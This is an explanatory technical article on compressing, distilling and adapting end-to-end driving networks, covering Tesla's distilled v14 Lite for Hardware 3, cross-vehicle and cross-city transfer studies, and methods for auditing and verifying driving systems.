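A unit might have weights of 0.42, −1.27, 0.08 and 0.003. Eight bits can hold whole numbers from −127 to 127, so a step of 0.01 is enough to reach −1.27. Four bits can hold only −7 to 7, so the step must be about 0.18.

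| Original weight | Input | 8-bit number | Rebuilt weight | 4-bit number | Rebuilt weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1 | 42 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.36 |
| −1.27 | 0.2 | −127 | −1.27 | −7 | −1.27 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 8 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original weights, the unit's output is 0.249. The 8-bit version gives 0.246 and the 4-bit version gives 0.109, less than half the original output. One unusually large weight can cause similar errors at eight bits. If the second weight were −12.7, the step would have to be ten times as large, and 0.08 would become 0.1. Engineers therefore often give each group of weights its own step size, or simulate the rounding during training so that the other weights can compensate.

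Reducing each weight from two bytes to one halves the memory a network needs and the bandwidth it uses. Engineers have little choice but to do this on Hardware 3, because its accelerators multiply 8-bit numbers.

### Pruning: removing weights

Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero. In the example, removing the weight of 0.003 would hardly change the output. But scattered zeros save little on many computers, which fetch and multiply a zero like any other number, so engineers often remove whole units instead. A layer of 1,000 units that receives 1,000 inputs and feeds another 1,000 units has two million incoming and outgoing weights. Removing 300 of the layer's units leaves 1.4 million.

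The difficulty is deciding which units the network can do without. Suppose removing one unit adds 0.01 to the loss in every scene, while removing another adds 5, but only in one scene out of 10,000. The second removal raises the average loss by only 0.0005, so a program that minimises the average loss removes that unit first, even though it might be the one that responds to a person lying in the road.

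Quantisation and pruning both start from the original weights, so the smaller network keeps much of the original's structure. Both methods are limited in how much they can change a network, so a developer who needs one an eighth of the size, or one with different kinds of layer, usually trains a new one.

### Distillation: learning from another network's choices

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to produce the same output as a trained network (the teacher) when given the same scene. The student's weights can start at random, and its layers need not correspond to the teacher's. Only outputs pass between the networks, so distillation avoids having to match their units, which is a major difficulty in merging.

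Suppose a planner chooses among several paths. It gives each path i a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is called the temperature and is 1 in normal use. With p for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's and y for the path the human driver took, a common form of the loss is

L = (1 − α) · (−ln q_y) + α · T² · Σ_i p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

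The first term gets smaller as the student's output gets closer to the recording, and it always uses T = 1. The second is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and grows as they diverge. The number α sets the balance between the two terms, and the factor T² keeps the second from shrinking when engineers raise the temperature.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the right-hand lane. The car can wait behind it, pass on the left, or squeeze past on the right, partly on the pavement. In the recording, the driver waited.

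| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pass on the left | 38% | 38% | 2% |
| Pass on the right | 2% | 2% | 38% |
| Loss against the recording | – | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Loss against the teacher (T = 1) | – | 0 | 1.06 |

Both students give waiting a probability of 60 percent, so the recording cannot distinguish them, but the teacher's probabilities can because they also cover the paths nobody took. The second term of the loss changes the student's score for each path in proportion to p_i − q_i. Student B's score for the left therefore rises in proportion to 0.36, its score for the right falls by the same amount, and its score for waiting does not change. If training could change the scores directly, a single step with a learning rate of 1 would reduce the probability of passing on the right from 38 to 30 percent and the loss from 1.06 to 0.82.

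A higher temperature makes unlikely paths count for more. At T = 2, the teacher's probability for the right-hand path rises from 2 to 9 percent, so the student learns more about how the teacher scores that path relative to other bad options. If the planner outputs one path instead of probabilities, engineers can train the student to reduce the distance between its path and the teacher's.

Distillation also gives developers example paths for training the student network, because the teacher can plan a path for any picture, including an artificial one or a recording from a robotaxi without a human driver.

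### Situations the student never saw

Distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's behaviour in the situations the student is shown, without copying the teacher's weights. Those weights may contain skills that the chosen situations never require.

Take a teacher that decides how hard to brake, in m/s², from two inputs that are each 1 or 0:

braking = 4 · (car ahead slowing) + 6 · (ladder in the road)

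A student with the same formula starts with both weights at 0.1 and trains on a million scenes, none with a ladder. The second input is always zero, so changing its weight never changes the loss. Training therefore leaves that weight at 0.1, while the first weight reaches 4. The student matches the teacher exactly in all million scenes and in other recordings without ladders, but it hardly brakes when it meets a ladder. Copying the teacher's weights would have carried over the second weight of 6, even if nobody at the company knew it was there.

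A real student is unlikely to fail so neatly, because its features overlap and something learned from boxes may help with ladders. But a student much smaller than the teacher may also lack room for everything the teacher can do and drop the less important features, as some of Elhage and colleagues' small networks did. Suppose 50 of the million scenes contain an overturned lorry, and the student gets all of them wrong but matches the teacher in 99 percent of the rest. Its overall agreement is 98.995 percent, which would appear as 99.0 in a report rounded to one decimal place.

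Engineers can add rare scenes, give them more weight in the loss, and measure agreement separately for each kind of hazard. But they have to think of the hazard first, as they do with probes and deletion tests.

There seem to be no good public measurements of this loss in distilled driving planners. The closest results from 2026 come from changing networks in other ways. Fine-tuning made Tang and colleagues' driving model better in ordinary scenes but worse with unusual objects, so an average over ordinary driving can hide damage to rare skills. Motzkus and Bernhard's planner scored lower when a nearly exact copy replaced one layer's activity, so a close imitation can still drive worse. To find out how much a student network typically loses, researchers would have to test it and its teacher on the same rare events.

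### Tesla's Hardware 3 and the distilled v14 Lite

Tesla has carried out the largest known transfer of this kind. From 2016 it told buyers that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, and it sold the software for as much as $15,000. In January 2025 Musk admitted that Hardware 3 was not powerful enough for unsupervised driving. Electrek (2025) reported that finance chief Vaibhav Taneja partly took this back that October, saying, "We've not completely given up on hardware 3."

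On Tesla's April 2026 earnings call, transcribed in *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026), Musk said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD". He said this was because it has one-eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth, which he called "the choke point" for autoregressive transformers. Owners could trade in their cars at a discount or have both the computer and the cameras replaced. Musk thought service centres would be too slow at making the replacements and proposed small factories in large cities.

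On the same call, Ashok Elluswamy announced a distilled form of version 14, the software that Hardware 4 cars were using. Tesla began sending this "v14 Lite" to selected customers with Hardware 3 cars on 29 June. Those cars had been stuck on version 12.6 since early 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*. Elluswamy wrote that the new build distilled version 14's driving behaviour for both the computer and the cameras of the older cars, so the distilled model also had to work with different images.

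*Tesla releases FSD V14 Lite for Hardware 3 vehicles* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the release notes, which describe Hardware 3 as learning to handle scenarios with version 14 "as a guide". According to the notes, this passes on the benefits of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, and of "offline models", presumably networks too large to run in a car. The older computer can thus gain from training methods that Tesla applied to other networks. The notes also list parking, reversing, fewer false slowdowns and better responses to pedestrians, traffic lights and cars cutting in.

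All these improvements are relative to the old software on Hardware 3. The notes don't compare the student with the teacher, so readers can't tell from them what the student failed to learn. Early reviews were favourable, but they provide little evidence about rare events. One owner praised the build after driving with it for an hour. When Tesla released version 15 in November, its self-driving lead Phil Duan claimed that it was 25 times safer than version 14, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). He added that the difference is hard to notice on any one drive and appears only over millions of miles. If so, a considerable loss of safety would also be hard to notice on a single drive.

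The driver still has to supervise v14 Lite at all times and can catch some of what it misses. Without a driver, the same gaps would matter far more. Musk's explanation concerns bandwidth, which is related to these gaps because less bandwidth means a smaller network, and a smaller network probably has less room for rare skills.

Some older cars received fewer functions than others. In October, v14.3 Lite reached Model S and Model X cars whose displays and menus run on an Intel processor. *特斯拉向 HW3 英特尔芯片版老款 Model S/X 推送 FSD v14 Lite*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that these cars could not reverse by themselves, start driving from a parked position or let the owner choose where to park on arrival. Distillation is probably not the cause, because Model 3 and Model Y cars with Hardware 3 and an Intel processor had all three functions in the same version.

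### Is the bandwidth one-eighth, 15 percent or a third?

Tesla's statements about Hardware 3's bandwidth do not match the chips' specifications. The memory on both chips has 128 data lines. On Hardware 3, each line carries 4.266 gigabits a second, and on Hardware 4 it carries 14. With eight bits to a byte, the peak bandwidths are

128 × 4.266 / 8 = 68 GB/s and 128 × 14 / 8 = 224 GB/s

| Per chip | Hardware 3 | Hardware 4 | Ratio |
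|---|---|---|---|
| Memory size | 8 GB | 16 GB | 2 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 68 GB/s | 224 GB/s | 3.3 |
| On-chip storage in the accelerators | 64 MB | 96 MB | 1.5 |
| Operations per second | 74 trillion | 122 trillion | 1.7 |

By these figures, Hardware 3 has 30 percent of Hardware 4's bandwidth. Musk put the share at one-eighth, or 12.5 percent, in April and at "~15%" in June. The June figure was for "effective" bandwidth, meaning what the chip achieves in use.

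Musk explained the gap at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that he blamed a hardware bug in a part of the chip that another company had designed, and said of the gap, "It was only supposed to be a 3x difference." That is close to the calculated 3.3. UA.News' *Маск признал дефект чипа HW3 примерно в 4 млн Tesla*, relaying Electrek, places the fault in the chip's network controller and calculates its effect. One-eighth of 224 is 28 GB/s, about 40 percent of the stated 68. Musk's 15 percent gives 34 GB/s, or half. One-eighth and 15 percent may be loose roundings of the same measurement.

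The explanation is plausible, since Bannon and colleagues' 2019 slides list the memory controller and the on-chip interconnect, which carries data between parts of the chip, among the standard components that Tesla took from the industry. But nobody outside Tesla appears to have measured the effective bandwidth, and Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla discovered the bug. Even without a bug, the June figure could have come from comparing one of the two chips in a Hardware 3 computer with both chips in a Hardware 4 computer. The single Hardware 3 chip has 15 percent of the combined peak bandwidth of the two Hardware 4 chips.

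Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) gives Hardware 4's memory bandwidth as about 384 GB/s. That would be 5.6 times Hardware 3's stated bandwidth, which contradicts Musk's "3x". Patel and Kostovic's figure of 224 GB/s is better because it follows from the type of memory.

At an invented rate of 25 full reads of the weights per second, Hardware 4 could run a 9 GB network. Hardware 3 could run 2.7 GB at its stated bandwidth, but only 1.1 GB at 28 GB/s. If Musk is right, the bug cut the largest network Hardware 3 could run by more than half. Tesla has not published the size of either network, so these figures show only how the limits compare.

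### The overheating reports of August 2026

Tesla extended v14 Lite to more cars in late July. Within about two weeks, some owners reported on X that their computers were overheating (Stumpf, *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers*, 5 August). They claimed temperatures of up to 102 °C. Above 90 °C, the car switches FSD off until the computer has cooled. A few said they needed a new computer.

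Stumpf called these reports anecdotes. Other owners with similar cars had no trouble, and it was unclear how common the problem was or whether v14 Lite had caused it. Tesla did not respond to his questions. A heavier workload could heat a chip more, but the update also arrived in the northern summer, in cars up to seven years old. A driver whose FSD stops working just after an update will also naturally suspect the update.

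*Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, claims more than the evidence supports. It states that the new software exceeded the computer's capacity and led directly to damage. The database labels this text as AI-generated, and the entry also states that some of the hardware problems began before the update. Establishing a cause would require comparing temperatures and failure rates in similar cars with the old and new software, in the same weather.

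### Hardware 3 owners at the end of 2026

Tesla's plans for replacing the computers became less definite during the year. In July, Musk said upgrading the older cars would make sense at some point, but with a later board than Hardware 4 (Electrek, 2026, *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD*). In October, Tesla skipped one of the five most popular shareholder questions, which was about the upgrades (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). At the December meeting, a shareholder asked whether owners could transfer their FSD purchase to a new Hardware 4 car at a discount. Musk answered "Yes" but gave no amount, date or conditions.

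It is also unclear whether Hardware 3 will get a distilled version 15. IT之家 reported in October that Tesla had ruled it out. In late November, version 15 had been seen only on Hardware 4 cars, and Tesla had reportedly not said whether Hardware 3 would get it. After the December meeting, *Tesla отказывается от апгрейда HW3 ради перехода на AI4* (2026) reported that Musk had neither promised it nor ruled it out.

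Hardware 4 may eventually run into the same limits. Musk says it is enough to drive better than a human, and that the more powerful AI5 chip will go into Tesla's humanoid robots instead of its cars. In April, however, he announced a revised Hardware 4 with twice the memory and about 10 percent more bandwidth. On 2 December, Reuters' *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory bandwidth issues, The Information reports* relayed that Tesla had abandoned another planned chip, AI4.5, because of memory bandwidth problems. According to the same report, which relies on unnamed sources, Tesla is studying whether AI5 and its successor could go into cars after all, perhaps in low-power versions, because the present designs use enough electricity to shorten their range.

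## What changes when the receiving car has other sensors, other brakes or other roads?

A network that can run on a car's computer can still drive that car badly. It was trained on pictures from cameras at a certain height and on example paths from a vehicle with certain brakes, so its weights are fitted to both. *MVAdapt* (2026), a proposal for adapting one model to many vehicles, points out that most research on end-to-end driving assumes a single fixed vehicle.

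### The same road point on another pixel row

Suppose a camera looks straight ahead over a flat road from a height of h metres. A point on the road at distance Z appears v pixel rows below the middle of the picture:

v = f · h / Z

Here f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. With f = 1,000 and h = 1.5 metres, a point 30 metres ahead appears 50 rows below the middle of the image. If a van carries the same camera at a height of 2 metres, the point appears 66.7 rows below the middle. A network trained only on the car associates that row with a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 / 66.7, or 22.5 metres, so it places the point 7.5 metres too close.

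| Camera on the receiving vehicle | Row of a point 30 m ahead | Distance the network infers |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 50 | 30 m |
| Height 2 m instead of 1.5 m | 66.7 | 22.5 m |
| Height 1 m instead of 1.5 m | 33.3 | 45 m |
| Focal length 1,200 instead of 1,000 | 60 | 25 m |
| Tilted down by 1 degree | 32.5 | 46 m |

Errors from a change in camera height or lens grow in proportion to distance, but errors from tilt grow much faster. With the camera tilted down by one degree, the network would estimate that a point 60 metres ahead was about 200 metres away.

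A network has no entry for h that a programmer could change from 1.5 to 2. It can also use other clues to distance, such as the apparent width of a lorry, which depends on the lens but not on the camera's height. On the van, these clues would imply a different distance than the pixel row does, so a real network's errors would be less regular than those in the table.

### Steering, delay and braking

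The vehicle's mechanics matter most if the network outputs the angle of the steering wheel. In a car with a steering ratio of 15, the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree of the front wheels. If the car's axles are 2.8 metres apart, a 45-degree turn of the steering wheel puts it on a curve with a radius of 53 metres. In a van with a steering ratio of 18 and 3.7 metres between the axles, the same command gives a radius of 85 metres. After 20 metres, the van is about 1.4 metres further towards the outside of the bend than the car.

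Delay has a similar effect. If the car's brakes respond 0.2 seconds after a command and the van's take 0.5 seconds, the van travels 6 metres further at 20 m/s before it begins to slow.

These differences also affect what the network sees next. *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (2026), which considers vehicles from microcars under a tonne to buses, notes that the same action changes the camera's view differently on each. This is a problem for world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop if the car takes a given action. Most of them learn the car's own motion and the behaviour of its surroundings together, which makes them fragile when the vehicle changes, according to *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025). That paper's driving model was more robust in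 simulation when it learned the two separately.

### Ways to make a network less dependent on one vehicle

Many planners convert the camera pictures into a shared view from above, such as AutoE2E's bird's-eye grid. For each cell, a program can use the camera's height, angle and lens to calculate which pixels show that piece of road. For a cell 30 metres ahead, it would use row 50 of the car's picture and row 66.7 of the van's. This corrects the position of objects but not their appearance, and a camera at 2 metres shows more of other cars' roofs than the training pictures did.

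Developers can also give the network the camera's calibration as extra inputs (its height, angle and focal length). This works only if those values vary during training. If the height h is 1.5 in every example, the network cannot learn how a different height should change its output.

The network can output a path and leave the steering and braking to a controller written for each vehicle, which allows for differences in mechanics. Xu and colleagues report that early networks that output control commands directly generalised poorly to new domains. But *Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics* (2026) points out that a planner with no information about the vehicle may output a path the vehicle cannot follow. Suppose the planner has learned to start braking 50 metres before a stop line, which is enough at 20 m/s for a car that brakes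 at 4 m/s². A van that manages only 3 m/s² needs 66.7 metres, so no controller can stop it at the line.

The alternative is to include the vehicle's properties in training, for instance by varying them at random or by giving the network the vehicle's size and speed limits. According to the same paper, though, most such methods need a new training stage or simulation model for every new robot.

Training on several camera arrangements makes a network more robust to a change of cameras, according to earlier work cited in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026). The paper's own method is meant to avoid the need for extra viewpoints by adding depth estimates from a large network trained to recover three-dimensional shape. This reduced the loss of performance from most changes of viewpoint, most clearly changes in tilt and height.

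Developers can convert the recordings instead of the network. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns footage from dashboard cameras, phones and other vehicles into the sensor data that a particular Waymo-type vehicle would have recorded. The team, at Waymo, wants to use rare events from such footage to validate the driving system. A single forward-facing camera doesn't show what was behind the car, so the program has to invent part of the sensor data.

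If only the sensors change, a company may want to keep its planner. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) applies model stitching to this case by connecting a new perception encoder to the decoder and driving policy of an older model.

### From Boston to Singapore with RoCA

New roads can cause problems even when the vehicle stays the same. The nuScenes dataset is useful for studying this because its recording cars had the same sensor layout in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and in Singapore, where it keeps left. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues at Qualcomm (2025) trained two published planners, VAD and SparseDrive, on data from one city and tested them on data from the other.

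Their method gives the planner a catalogue to learn from. The planner describes its situation internally as a list of numbers, e. The catalogue contains about 7,000 such lists for the car and the vehicles around it, each paired with a recorded path and grouped with similar manoeuvres. For a new situation, a program picks a group and predicts the path by a method called a Gaussian process:

path = w̄ + κ(e, B) · κ(B, B)⁻¹ · (W − w̄)

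B contains the group's situations, W contains their paths, and w̄ is the average of those paths. The function κ measures how similar two situations are and approaches zero when they have little in common. If nothing in the group resembles the new situation, the prediction therefore falls back to the group's average path, and the calculated uncertainty is high.

The researchers then train the planner further to agree with these predictions, giving more weight to those that are more certain. The car doesn't need the catalogue after this training. If recordings from the new city lack a usable human path, the researchers can use the catalogue's prediction instead.

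| Collision rate (%) | VAD, Boston to Singapore | VAD, Singapore to Boston | SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner, not adapted | 0.430 | 0.224 | 0.174 | 0.241 |
| RoCA in training, not adapted | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning in the new city | 0.263 | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| RoCA, adapted without human paths | 0.192 | 0.172 | 0.132 | 0.115 |
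| RoCA, adapted with human paths | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.096 | 0.104 |

The Boston-trained VAD with RoCA had a collision rate of 0.211 percent in Singapore before any adaptation, less than half the original planner's 0.430 percent. It also did better than the version fine-tuned on Singapore recordings. SparseDrive benefited less from RoCA, and ordinary fine-tuning was clearly better for that planner than RoCA without adaptation.

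Some of RoCA's improvement has little to do with changing cities. It also cut VAD's collision rate, from 0.39 to 0.24 percent, when Yasarla and colleagues trained and tested VAD on both cities together. Their test of transfer between cities doesn't include a planner trained in Singapore from the start, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between the cities remained.

A small amount of local data did not always help. Fine-tuning SparseDrive on a random 5, 10 or 15 percent of the Singapore samples gave collision rates of 0.198, 0.201 and 0.185 percent, all higher than the 0.174 percent without fine-tuning. Using RoCA with the 5 percent of samples it was most uncertain about gave a rate of 0.135 percent.

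All these tests are open-loop, so they can't show whether a planner trained in Boston would drift to the wrong side of the road in Singapore. A "collision" means only that the planned path crosses the place where another vehicle was in the recording. The validation set has about 6,000 samples across both cities. Even if all of them came from Singapore, collision rates of 0.430 and 0.211 percent would correspond to only about 26 and 13 samples. The results are good evidence that RoCA's paths are closer to human driving in a new city, but weak evidence about how often a car would crash there.

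### Learning the new city while driving

Jin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OEL-AD*, address the same change of city by letting the network adjust its weights on the road. Their planner proposes several paths with probabilities p_k, and the program calculates how undecided it is:

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

The entropy H is 0.39 for three paths with probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 percent, and 1.09 for probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent. If H exceeds a preset limit, the program compares the predicted positions of the 35 surrounding objects that most influence the plan with the positions the network detects a moment later. It uses the error to update the weights for perception and prediction, at a learning rate of 0.0000003.

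The researchers tested this on nuScenes recordings, with SparseDrive as the base. For plans reaching three seconds ahead, adaptation lowered the collision rate from 0.459 to 0.377 percent for a planner moved from Singapore to Boston, and from 0.797 to 0.753 percent for one moved the other way. They also claim better perception, but the detection score rose only from 0.2453 to 0.2454 in Boston and from 0.2982 to 0.2993 in Singapore. The collision rates are not comparable with RoCA's. Jin and colleagues report that the unadapted SparseDrive collides in 0.38 percent of cases in Singapore, averaged over one, two and three seconds, which is more than twice the rate in the RoCA experiments.

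The network's own detections also serve as the correct answers for its training. If it fails to detect an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, the program has no later position to compare with the prediction, so it learns nothing from the mistake. Each car would also end up with different, untested weights, which conflicts with the principle of validating software and then freezing it.

### One network for three sets of cameras

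Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HEAT*, study a wider difference, where cities, traffic and cameras all change. They trained one planner on recordings from nuScenes, NAVSIM and Waymo. The nuScenes car has six cameras and the others have eight, so the researchers added two blank images to every nuScenes scene.

A version trained only on NAVSIM planned positions that were off by an average of 5.98 metres on nuScenes and 6.43 metres on Waymo's recordings. Training on all three datasets reduced these errors but lowered several planners' scores on NAVSIM.

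| Planner | NAVSIM score, trained on NAVSIM only | NAVSIM score, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 83.8 | 55.6 |
| BEVPlanner++ | 79.0 | 69.6 |
| LAW | 84.6 | 72.3 |
| HEAT without its additions | 83.2 | 71.4 |
| HEAT | – | 85.2 |

Pooling recordings avoids the problems of merging weights but creates a different one. When Cho and colleagues examined the simple version's internal values, they found that scenes clustered by dataset instead of by what the car had to do.

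HEAT counteracts this by sorting the training scenes into 18 groups by the path the human driver took. A world model, used only in preparation, provides typical internal values for each group. Training pulls the planner's internal values for a scene towards those of its own group and away from the others, so the later layers receive similar values for a left turn whichever car recorded it. The planner also uses stored values from similar situations to refine its path. The NAVSIM score was 72.3 with all the scenes in one group, 78.8 with three groups and 84.8 with six, which supports the idea that sorting by manoeuvre is responsible for the improvement.

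The full version of HEAT had an average error of 0.35 metres on nuScenes and 0.68 metres on Waymo's recordings. But HEAT had trained on every dataset it was tested on, and Cho and colleagues leave unfamiliar cities and vehicles to future work. A carmaker could use the method to build one network for three existing car models, but would still have to collect recordings from a fourth. Like Motzkus and Bernhard, Cho and colleagues call their NAVSIM test closed-loop, although the benchmark's title describes the simulation as non-reactive.

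### What Wayve and Waabi claim about new vehicles

Companies report far easier transfers than these experiments suggest. The results below are all company claims. Wayve's figures come from its press release, published by Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, and from two trade reports, EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* and UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025). The lorry developer Waabi (2026) describes its own test.

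| Transfer | Company | New data | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To an unnamed vehicle model | Wayve | 100 hours | eight times better than before |
| From Britain to the United States | Wayve | 100 hours, then 400 more | five times better, then 40 times better |
| From Britain and the United States to Germany | Wayve | none | three times better than the first American test |
| To Japan | Wayve | one month of local driving | twice as good as before |
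| From a Peterbilt 579 to a Volvo VNL Autonomous | Waabi | none | full performance from the first mile |

Wayve's 100 hours is the only specific figure here for adapting to a different vehicle, and the announcement doesn't name the vehicle or say how the eightfold improvement was measured. If the car had needed help every kilometre at first, an eightfold improvement would mean it needed help every eight kilometres. A large multiple, such as the 40-fold improvement in the United States, partly reflects how badly the network drove at first.

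In 2022 Wayve said that one model could drive both a passenger car and a van (Brook-Jones, 2022, *Wayve enables autonomous driving across multiple vehicle types with single AI*). Its software now also runs in Nissan Ariya prototypes with 11 cameras, five radars and a laser scanner, according to S&P Global, which does not state how much training data was used. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, says that Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities without fine-tuning for any of them. It attributes this to training data from over 70 countries and many vehicle models, so the network may have needed little new data because its earlier training was so varied.

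Waabi makes the most ambitious claim. It says the Volvo has different sensors, controls and physical characteristics, yet drove on highways and city streets without new recordings, simulation data or fine-tuning. Waabi gives no distance, route or failure rate, so "from the first mile" could describe a short demonstration or months of driving. Both vehicles are heavy lorries, so the change is smaller than from a car to a van. Volvo designed its lorry to accept driving software from different developers, and the lorry's control system may have done some of the adaptation that a network would otherwise have to learn.

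## How can anyone check what a driving network has learned?

Outsiders cannot easily confirm Waabi's claim that its network drove an unfamiliar lorry at full performance from the first mile. An audit would help. Here, an audit means evidence that outsiders can check about what a system will do and why. The reasons matter because a system can behave well for a bad reason. For example, if Motzkus and Bernhard's planner treats a car stopped close ahead as a sign of a red light, it could pass many traffic-light tests and then fail at an empty junction.

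An outsider can check only what a company or regulator discloses. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified the crashes in American federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn from the filings.

### Why code reviews reveal little about weights

Safety engineers can check ordinary code, such as the van's following-distance formula, by tracing each requirement to the lines that implement it, reading those lines, and testing the program until every branch has run at least once.

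In AutoE2E, no specific lines of code implement the requirement to stop at red lights. Engineers can link the requirement to recordings of drivers who stopped and to a test that checks whether the car stops. But what the network learned from those recordings is stored in 80 million weights, and reading them one by one would not show when the car brakes.

Branch coverage fails because the code that runs a network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single picture can execute nearly all of it. The branching happens instead in the network's units, which pass on either a nonzero value or zero. Motzkus and Bernhard mention a testing framework based on neuron coverage, which in its simplest form is the share of units that become active in at least one test.

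Neuron coverage can also mislead. Suppose a network should return the absolute value of x, but both its hidden units have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of ½. The test x = 3 activates both units, so neuron coverage is 100 percent, and the network correctly returns 3. But for x = −3, it returns 0 instead of 3.

In a modular car, engineers can test perception separately from planning. End-to-end training removes the clear interfaces that make this possible. Motzkus and Bernhard write that engineers usually fix errors by repeatedly changing the data and retraining, "guided mainly by best guesses". Xu and colleagues recommend a version tree that links each trained network to its training data, as a partial substitute for requirement tracing. If a new version gets worse at roundabouts, engineers can look for the cause among the recordings they added or removed.

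### How many miles without a death are enough?

Road tests avoid the weights altogether and measure what the car does. If a car causes deaths at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 percent when

e^(−rn) = 0.05, or r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a death, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3/n deaths per mile. Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to self-driving cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its rate is no higher.

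Every death raises the number of miles required. The last column below assumes two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's rate in 2025 according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

| Deaths during the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match human drivers | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million | 4.2 years |
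| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million | 5.6 years |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 964 million | 9.3 years |

Showing that a car is better than human drivers can take much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better car about 43. That gap is only just large enough to rule out chance at this confidence level. The paper objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy hardly affects a comparison of 43 deaths with 54, but it matters for a fleet with only one or two deaths. The table above uses the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts.

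Less severe outcomes can be assessed sooner. The RAND report puts injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a system matches human drivers on injuries. Waymo compares its own crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. It counts 5 crashes with injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 66, and 7 with injured cyclists, compared with an expected 46. It counts 6 head-on collisions in which an airbag opened, compared with an expected 7, but these numbers are too close and too small to show a difference. Waymo chose the benchmark, but it publishes detailed crash and mileage data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

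These results are strong for common kinds of crash but less informative about rare ones, and they don't explain why the car drives as it does.

### When new weights replace the tested ones

As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out, changing the software restarts the count of miles driven. If a company drives two million miles a week and replaces its network every seven weeks, each version drives 14 million miles. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 21 per 100 million miles, about 20 times the human rate. The company can include earlier versions' miles only if it has reason to believe that the new version drives at least as well.

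That is hard to establish after retraining, and harder after merging. Averaging Lu and colleagues' city and countryside driving networks more than halved the city score, so a good record for the original city network would not have shown how well the merged network drives.

Developers reply that they don't rely on mileage alone. They combine several cheaper tests, each of which has its own blind spot.

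| Test | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario suite | The new network plans for stored scenes, and engineers compare it with the old one | Situations nobody stored |
| Closed-loop simulation | The network drives in a simulated world that responds to it | Differences between the simulation and real roads |
| Silent running, or shadow mode | The new network makes plans in real cars while the old one, or a person, drives | The consequences of its own driving |
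| Staged release | The new network first drives a small part of the fleet | Faults too rare to appear in a small fleet |

Silent running would probably have missed AutoE2E's tendency to continue its own turns, because the record of recent turning would have come from whoever was actually driving.

A staged release can miss rare faults. If a car mishandles one in 1,000 encounters with school buses, a first stage with 300 encounters has only a 26 percent chance of revealing the fault. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 3,000 encounters. A company can arrange those encounters on a test track or in simulation if it knows which skill retraining may have damaged, but it often doesn't know.

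### Proving something about every input

In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a network has a certain property for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tested.

An engineer might want to prove that the two-unit network A, which computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), never outputs more than 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the method ignores that the two units are never active together. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

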